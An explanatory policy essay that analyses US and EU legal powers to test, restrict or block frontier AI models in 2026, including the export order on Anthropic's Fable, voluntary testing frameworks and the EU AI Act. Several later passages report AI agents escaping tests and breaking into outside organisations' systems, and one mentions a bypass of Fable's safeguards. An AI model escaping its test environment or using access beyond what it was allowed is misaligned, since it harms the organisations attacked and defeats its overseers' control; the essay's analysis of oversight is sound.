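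Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The same section sets out an interagency and public-notice process for identifying such technologies. Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

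Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He explained that is-informed letters don't go through the review that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). His explanation fits an ordinary is-informed letter, but it doesn't settle whether the department could also use § 4817 without following the process in that section.

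The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that finds unknown software flaws would interest those services, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of it reaching them had a factual basis. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign national in every country. He could argue that a hostile service might borrow or steal a Canadian's account, but it might just as easily steal an American's, and his order did not cover Americans.

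### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Both provisions apply only to exports. Sending an item abroad is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export" and treat as an export to that person's home country. If Larch's maker gave a copy of the weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, it would probably have exported them to India, but it would not have done so if she were a permanent resident of the United States.

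An ordinary user receives only a reply to her prompt, never the model's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| What the government treats as the export | Who needs a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A developer that gives foreign staff or partners a copy | Leaves ordinary users alone, because the weights never reach them |
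| Particular outputs, such as attack code | A developer whose model gives such outputs to foreign users | Lutnick's letter did not identify any |
| Any use of the running model | A developer with any foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service outside its rules |

Lutnick's letter seems to depend on the last reading, which has the weakest support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that providing remote access is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't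 cover it. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

The government's best answer is that someone can copy some of a model's abilities just by using it. In distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the replies, without copying the first model's weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be difficult for the company to argue that the danger is only theoretical.

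Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the regulations still leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction isn't enough to bring object code under that definition, it shouldn't be enough for a model.

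The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may be much easier on a large scale. Even so, the argument from distillation justifies a narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. A student in Toronto can't rebuild Larch from its replies to 40 questions for an essay. But a rival that runs 20,000 accounts, each asking 500 questions a day, collects 10 million replies a day and may learn a great deal. The government could require a licence for querying on that scale, or require developers to detect and block it. Distillation also threatens every successful model that people can query, so it doesn't explain why the order covered only two models.

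Rozenshtein thinks the middle reading is arguable, since the regulations define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. A reply that teaches someone to build a controlled cyber tool might qualify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* goes further, arguing that existing law clearly covers some outputs and that the developer is usually the exporter, even when a user has tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute, whose research the article describes, tested models from four American developers. Each produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably fall under the separate export rules for military technology, even though the testers did not try to bypass its safeguards.

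This reading avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the reply. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick named the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their replies would help anyone develop. Most of Fable's replies had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. A ban on all foreign use would need evidence that the filters could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

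Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada who used Fable, sued in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to block, so the question may stay open until the government issues another order that raises it.

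A later BIS rule does not clarify the position. Since November 19 the bureau has required licences for certain advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to the old guidance on cloud computing. The rule helps the government show that it no longer regards remote use as beyond its reach. But it applies to physically shipped chips, and someone who prompts Larch receives no hardware. The same rule removed model weights from the control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that control.

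### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written for shortages, so it is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop. The president can require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not.

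The act's usefulness to him depends on what he wanted changed. Anthropic's limits on military use were contractual, so he could have demanded the model without those terms, and no engineer would have had to alter it. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would probably have replied that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, since otherwise any supplier could escape the act by writing its objections into its standard contract.

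A demand to retrain Claude so that it refused less would have been much harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic has never sold a version of Claude without its trained refusals. The department can override that exception with a specific direction, and the president's power to allocate services is broadly worded. But ordering researchers to create a product they object to goes further than ordering a factory to make more of its usual tyres. Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was dictating what its model says, in breach of the First Amendment. Courts have not decided whether the act allows the government to compel such retraining.

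The Defense Production Act lets the government stop a model only indirectly, such as by allocating so much of a developer's computing power to defence work that little remains for the public. Its power to demand information is more useful. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could revive the requirement and learn about a dangerous model before its release, when there is still time for an orderly decision.

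### Emergency economic powers

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses the Act for sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Act suits a hosted model better than export law in one respect, because the government wouldn't have to show that the user had received any technology.

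But Congress has barred the government from using this act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers may well count as such materials, a point Legion raised in its complaint. The Harvard Law Review essay considers an existing emergency declaration on communications technology as a possible basis, but finds it a poor fit because the declaration targets imports from foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Overall, the essay rates this route as even shakier than export controls.

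Both routes are also flawed in practice because they are designed for dealings with foreigners, and a criminal in the United States can misuse a bypass as easily as one abroad. The June order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If developers learn to verify nationality, the next such order might leave a dangerous model available to Americans.

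### Speed without a published standard

Rozenshtein considered the export order more legally plausible than the supply-chain designation, but he called it "standardless" and wanted Congress to set criteria and a process. Amodei had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

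Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because earlier courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Center for Data Innovation thinks the administration could adopt written notice, deadlines and appeals without waiting for Congress. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the power itself and regards the order as the mandatory preclearance that the president had disclaimed on June 2. That is a fair complaint about policy, but the June 2 order only denied creating a licensing power and left existing export law in place.

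Kessler said in defence that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and had not acted on "a phone call". He added that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A detailed public rule can indeed help an adversary stay just below a threshold, and it may be out of date within months.

When lawmakers pressed him about the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave an unacceptable risk. But without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can tell whether its experts supported the shutdown.

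Most of the missing protections would not have slowed the government down. It could have published general criteria months earlier. With a one-page explanation on June 12, Anthropic's engineers would have known what to repair. Some information has to stay secret, but the government already has a system for showing classified evidence to cleared contractors. A hearing could have followed the shutdown, as the supply-chain law allows in an emergency. The department took two weeks to make its first exception to the order, which could instead have lapsed after ten days unless the department justified it to an independent reviewer.

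An emergency order also needs to be narrow enough to allow the repair. Lutnick's order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models until June 26, and Rozenshtein had warned that such a ban could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70%. Many of those people are citizens or permanent residents whom the order didn't cover, but losing even a fifth of a repair team would slow the repair.

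The secrecy also makes selective punishment hard to rule out. Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier quarrels, but Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. A written standard, applied to every model of similar ability, would have protected the company and spared the government that suspicion.

The power can affect companies that never receive a letter. Kessler told lawmakers that developers now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary path in the June 2 order. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". On June 26, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer in that position can't easily tell what it must do to avoid a shutdown, because the official bar is "Mythos level", which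 has no public definition.

Export controls also work only while a company subject to American law controls access to the model. Lutnick could cut off access to Fable worldwide in an evening because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. He could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests.

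## The case for voluntary cooperation on testing and release

In June 2026, officials heard about the bypass of Anthropic's Fable 5 two days after the model's release and had to decide within hours what to do. Supporters of voluntary cooperation want the government and the developer to look for such problems together before release, while only a few people have the model.

Developers and governments each have information the other needs. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model and where its safeguards tend to fail. Intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are active and which government networks are weak, but they can't put that in a public regulation. Under an agreement, a few people with security clearances can share this information and replace tests the next month if they prove too easy. Legislators find it hard to keep up with the technology. Duball, in *White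 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a House task force's earlier report on AI.

The White House also has economic reasons. In his order of June 2, President Trump credited America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and CBS News describes a prevailing belief in the administration that the country must outpace China. In September Trump added that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That is a reason to rely on the developers' engineers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is policing itself well.

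The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports part of this approach. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) praises an agreement, described below, that lets companies adapt their controls as models change and choose their own auditors without a government licence. The paper objects that the agreement sets out the industry's duties but does not limit what the government may do to a company that fails to meet them.

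### The order of June 2

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days. It also involves the commerce secretary, whereas the draft gave instructions directly to the director of NIST, the standards laboratory.

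*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a leaked draft. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Tech Policy Press points out that both the draft and the final order rule out such an approval requirement for AI.

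The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House and other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that test.
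4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model for defence before attackers can.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners' stage comes afterward and the order sets no length for it. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a test goes badly.

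Suppose a model called Larch is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Before releasing it to the public, its developer gives the government access for 30 days, then gives 40 hospitals and software suppliers access for another 28. The hospitals and suppliers quickly find 300 serious flaws, and the suppliers fix 75 a week, so all of them are fixed by the time Larch is released. Without this second period of early access, criminals could have used Larch to look for the same flaws before any were fixed.

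But if each day of sales is worth $5 million to Larch's maker, the two stages cost it $290 million. A rival that skips both can take some of its customers in the meantime. A voluntary scheme therefore favours less cautious companies unless nearly every developer joins.

The bar on licensing does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the government used such powers ten days later to issue an export order on Anthropic's models. The White House order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. It calls for protecting trade secrets and guarding against insider threats, but a developer whose secrets leaked from a government test would have to sue under another law.

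The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the executive order as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture". Another firm, Skadden, wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The order directed them to design it with AI developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework was final but did not describe its contents.

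The White House's framework was still secret in September. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish it. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI did announce that it had submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". The *CAISI Letter* (2026), a letter on federal testing published by Senator Budd's office, had argued in June that open findings help other researchers.

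There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train its model to do well on questions it had seen, and an attacker might learn something from some of them. But the government could publish the review procedure, including how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a developer can dispute it, without revealing the questions. A small company that missed the August briefing would need that information to decide whether to take part.

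### What government testers can and can't do

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, do most of the hands-on testing. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under the agreements, it would get access to major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements in return, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute shared its results with the American one.

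The two institutes publish only some of what they find. In late 2024 they released joint reports on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In the o1 report, the American testers said the model had solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, against 35% for the best model they compared it with. Most of the evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 never led to a public report. A developer would probably be less willing to share an unreleased model if it expected the institutes to publish every weakness they found.

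Neither institute can stop a release. The British government said when it set up its institute in 2023 that the body was not a regulator, and the government's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is not legally binding. If British testers found a serious danger in Larch, they could warn ministers and the public, but its maker could still release the model.

Neither CAISI nor the British institute can restrict a model itself, but CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, can do so through export controls, which gives CAISI's advice more weight. The British institute may get franker cooperation from some companies because it has less to threaten them with.

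### OpenAI's staged release

The administration tried voluntary cooperation before its framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

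OpenAI agreed. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. On July 29, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a version of the model as newly released, so the restriction lasted less than five weeks.

Some evidence suggests real cooperation. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the export order that shut down Anthropic's models, and had given them a preview of what the model could do. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was treating every model of that calibre the same way.

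But the request became public only 13 days after that export order. The day before, Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, though no law required their approval.

A company in that position can estimate what a refusal would cost. Suppose Larch's maker would lose $150 million by limiting its release for a month. If refusing adds a 10% chance of an export order that would cost it $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $200 million. That is more than the cost of agreeing, so the company should agree even if it thinks the request is pointless. To outsiders, its cooperation will look the same as if officials had persuaded it. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether OpenAI cooperated because it was persuaded or because it wanted to avoid the risks of refusing,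 and it may have been some of both.

Later reports suggest that GPT-5.6 was not an isolated case. Defense One (2026) reported in August that an NSA official wanted access to all AI models. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what a rejection involved. If developers can't release models that officials have rejected, the arrangement is very close to the preclearance that the June order disclaims.

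### A request to pause research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

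According to VandeHei, officials were alarmed because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told them of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly reported them. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research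 won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The statement fits either a polite refusal or a partial pause that the companies chose not to mention. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. If they did refuse, they had faced no public penalty by December 6. The White House even promoted their statement. The government also had less to threaten them with than in June, because an export order restricts who receives a model or technology but doesn't stop American staff from studying mathematics.

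The cooperation seems to have worked well on disclosure, because defenders got an early warning while attackers learned very little about where to look. The companies consulted officials about what to reveal and when. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the change in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

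The NSA had tried something similar before. In the 1970s, academics began to publish strong ciphers, in a field the agency had almost to itself until then. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities.

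A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary review system in 1981. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could suggest changes or ask an author not to publish. A five-member committee would advise on disputes, but authors could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought restraints on research would leave the public with weaker protection.

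In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company agreed not to publish it. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. The government did not prosecute him. Anyone who had a copy could defeat the agreement by publishing the paper, and the same would be true of an agreement to withhold a short proof that a widely used cipher is weak.

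The older scheme was much less demanding of researchers because it covered only publication, whereas the NSA reportedly asked in 2026 for a pause in the research itself. It also had a public procedure and outside advisers. Similar advisers would be useful today because the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and these jobs can conflict. A weakness that the public doesn't know about endangers Americans but gives the agency an opportunity to spy. A panel of outsiders with security clearances could judge, without publishing anything secret, whether a request for silence was meant to give defenders time or to keep a weakness available for spying.

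### The Joint Commitment

The administration's broadest agreement covers how companies run themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not among them.

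The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits. The first includes monitoring a model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its developer intends. CNA reported that the signatories met officials on December 3 to set dates.

| Layer | What each company promised | Target date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | What makes controls "robust" |
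| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can delay a release |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Who is qualified; who sees the report outside the company |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Meet by January 31, 2027 | What happens if the directors are ignored |

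The accord covers a company's procedures, while the June framework covers a particular model. An auditor could find that all of Larch's controls work as designed even if Larch is too dangerous to release. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or sets a risk level at which the company must stop. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also described the accord as a start.

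The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new laboratory declined to sign the accord. Courts might treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, making a company that ignored it more likely to lose a negligence case, but that could take years. If courts did so, smaller companies would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from government action, and whether the penalty for a bad one might be another export order.

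In October the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). None of the four layers mentions reports to the government. The request is sensible, and supporters say that one advantage of agreements is that such additions can be made quickly. But a company that signed in September could not have known what it would be asked to do in October, or what would happen if it refused.

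### Whether consumer law could enforce the promises

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to enforce it under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. These include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has long used this law against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The accord's language about building trust "with customers and the public" would help the FTC argue that the companies were addressing consumers.

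The FTC's chances would depend on which promise a company broke. If Larch's maker advertised that an outside auditor checks its controls but never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. The case would be much weaker if the auditor did the work and missed a flaw, or if experts disagreed about whether the controls were "robust". Missing a target date would not usually be deceptive if the company had honestly meant to meet it.

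The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under Section 5. It can order the company to stop deceiving people and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. So Larch's maker might break its promise once with little penalty, but it would then have a legal duty backed by fines. Investigations often take a year or more, which is too slow to affect a particular model's release.

The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Duball noted that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and don't need the president's approval, so they may be more likely to sue.

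Enforcement of this kind would also affect what companies are willing to promise. The law on deception applies to what a company tells people, so a developer that never signed the accord has no promise to break, and one that did sign would be safer describing its controls vaguely than precisely. If regulators sued over precise promises first, companies would have good reason to make fewer of them.

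## The case for a power to block models set out in statute

A statute would bind every developer, including one that has signed no accord and made no public commitments. Supporters of a statute agree with security officials that the state must sometimes stop a dangerous model. But they want the legislature to decide in advance which tests count, who runs them and how long the testers have. A developer whose model fails would get written reasons and could appeal to a court.

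Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can break into more than 10 of 50 simulated hospital networks with its safeguards switched on. An agency has 30 days to run the test, and a model called Larch breaks into 14. The agency must send the results to Larch's developer within a week. The developer can then strengthen its filters and ask for a second test, or argue in court that the simulation was unrealistic. It doesn't have to guess what would satisfy the officials, and its rivals face the same test.

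Neither the export order on Fable 5 nor the White House's secret voluntary framework worked this way. After the June shutdown, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country could now stop a model but had not settled who should decide and on what evidence, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

### Amodei's outline for a law

The blocking power that Anthropic proposed in June would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Quartz (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and named five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise the details:

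- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk were unacceptable, the authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use under a clear procedure.
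- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** The authorities could block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

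The speed limit is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants people to have time to study each model before it helps design the next. He rejects a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead. But he thinks self-regulation is inadequate, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

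The power over internal use is the largest change from current law. A model can do damage before its release, as several did in the summer of 2026 when they escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. A law that applied only from release would take effect too late for those cases.

Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Five weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anyone judging the company's position should therefore look at the bills it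 supports as well as the essay.

People outside the laboratories, including the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, have made similar demands. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, asks what legal authority would allow the government to make a company change its model, and whether the company could dispute the result. It also warns officials against using security reviews to limit AI performance in general.

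Others consider Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would not depend on regulators judging each model correctly, but it would still need tests to decide which models were too powerful.

### What the European Union can already do

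The EU's AI Act is the main law of this kind in force in the West. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category by default, though its developer can argue that it is an exception.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

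Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

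These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now take these steps:

1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
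4. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
5. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure.

The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. So the Act provides reasons, a hearing and an appeal. It is weaker on published tests, because it doesn't say how capable a model must be before the Commission may withdraw it.

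The largest possible fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August, ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a repost of a Fortune newsletter, reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of it.

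But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which lowers the limit on fines for a fast-growing company and makes a restriction a much greater threat to it than a fine. Suppose Larch's maker had sales of €6 billion last year and has €65 billion this year. Its maximum fine is €180 million, about one day of its current sales. If a fifth of those sales are in Europe, it would lose as much in sales if it were barred from the European market for five days.

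### The first investigations and the research exemption

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had misconfigured Claude's environment and left it connected to the real internet. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google reported in September.

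The Commission judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. It received the replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

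The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, because the hacks happened during internal tests. If Larch escaped a test a month before its release, its maker could argue that the Act did not yet cover it.

The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that the exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks real companies is clearly operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition. The better answer is that Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is strongest if the model that escaped was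 already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. It is weaker for a model nobody outside the company has used, and if it fails, Europe will have no equivalent of Amodei's proposed power over internal use.

Supporters of emergency powers can also point to the timetable. The Commission will have taken about five months from OpenAI's disclosure to open a case, whereas the US government shut down Fable within a day of hearing about the bypass. A law can avoid much of that delay by allowing a short emergency stop and requiring the full procedure afterwards.

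### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

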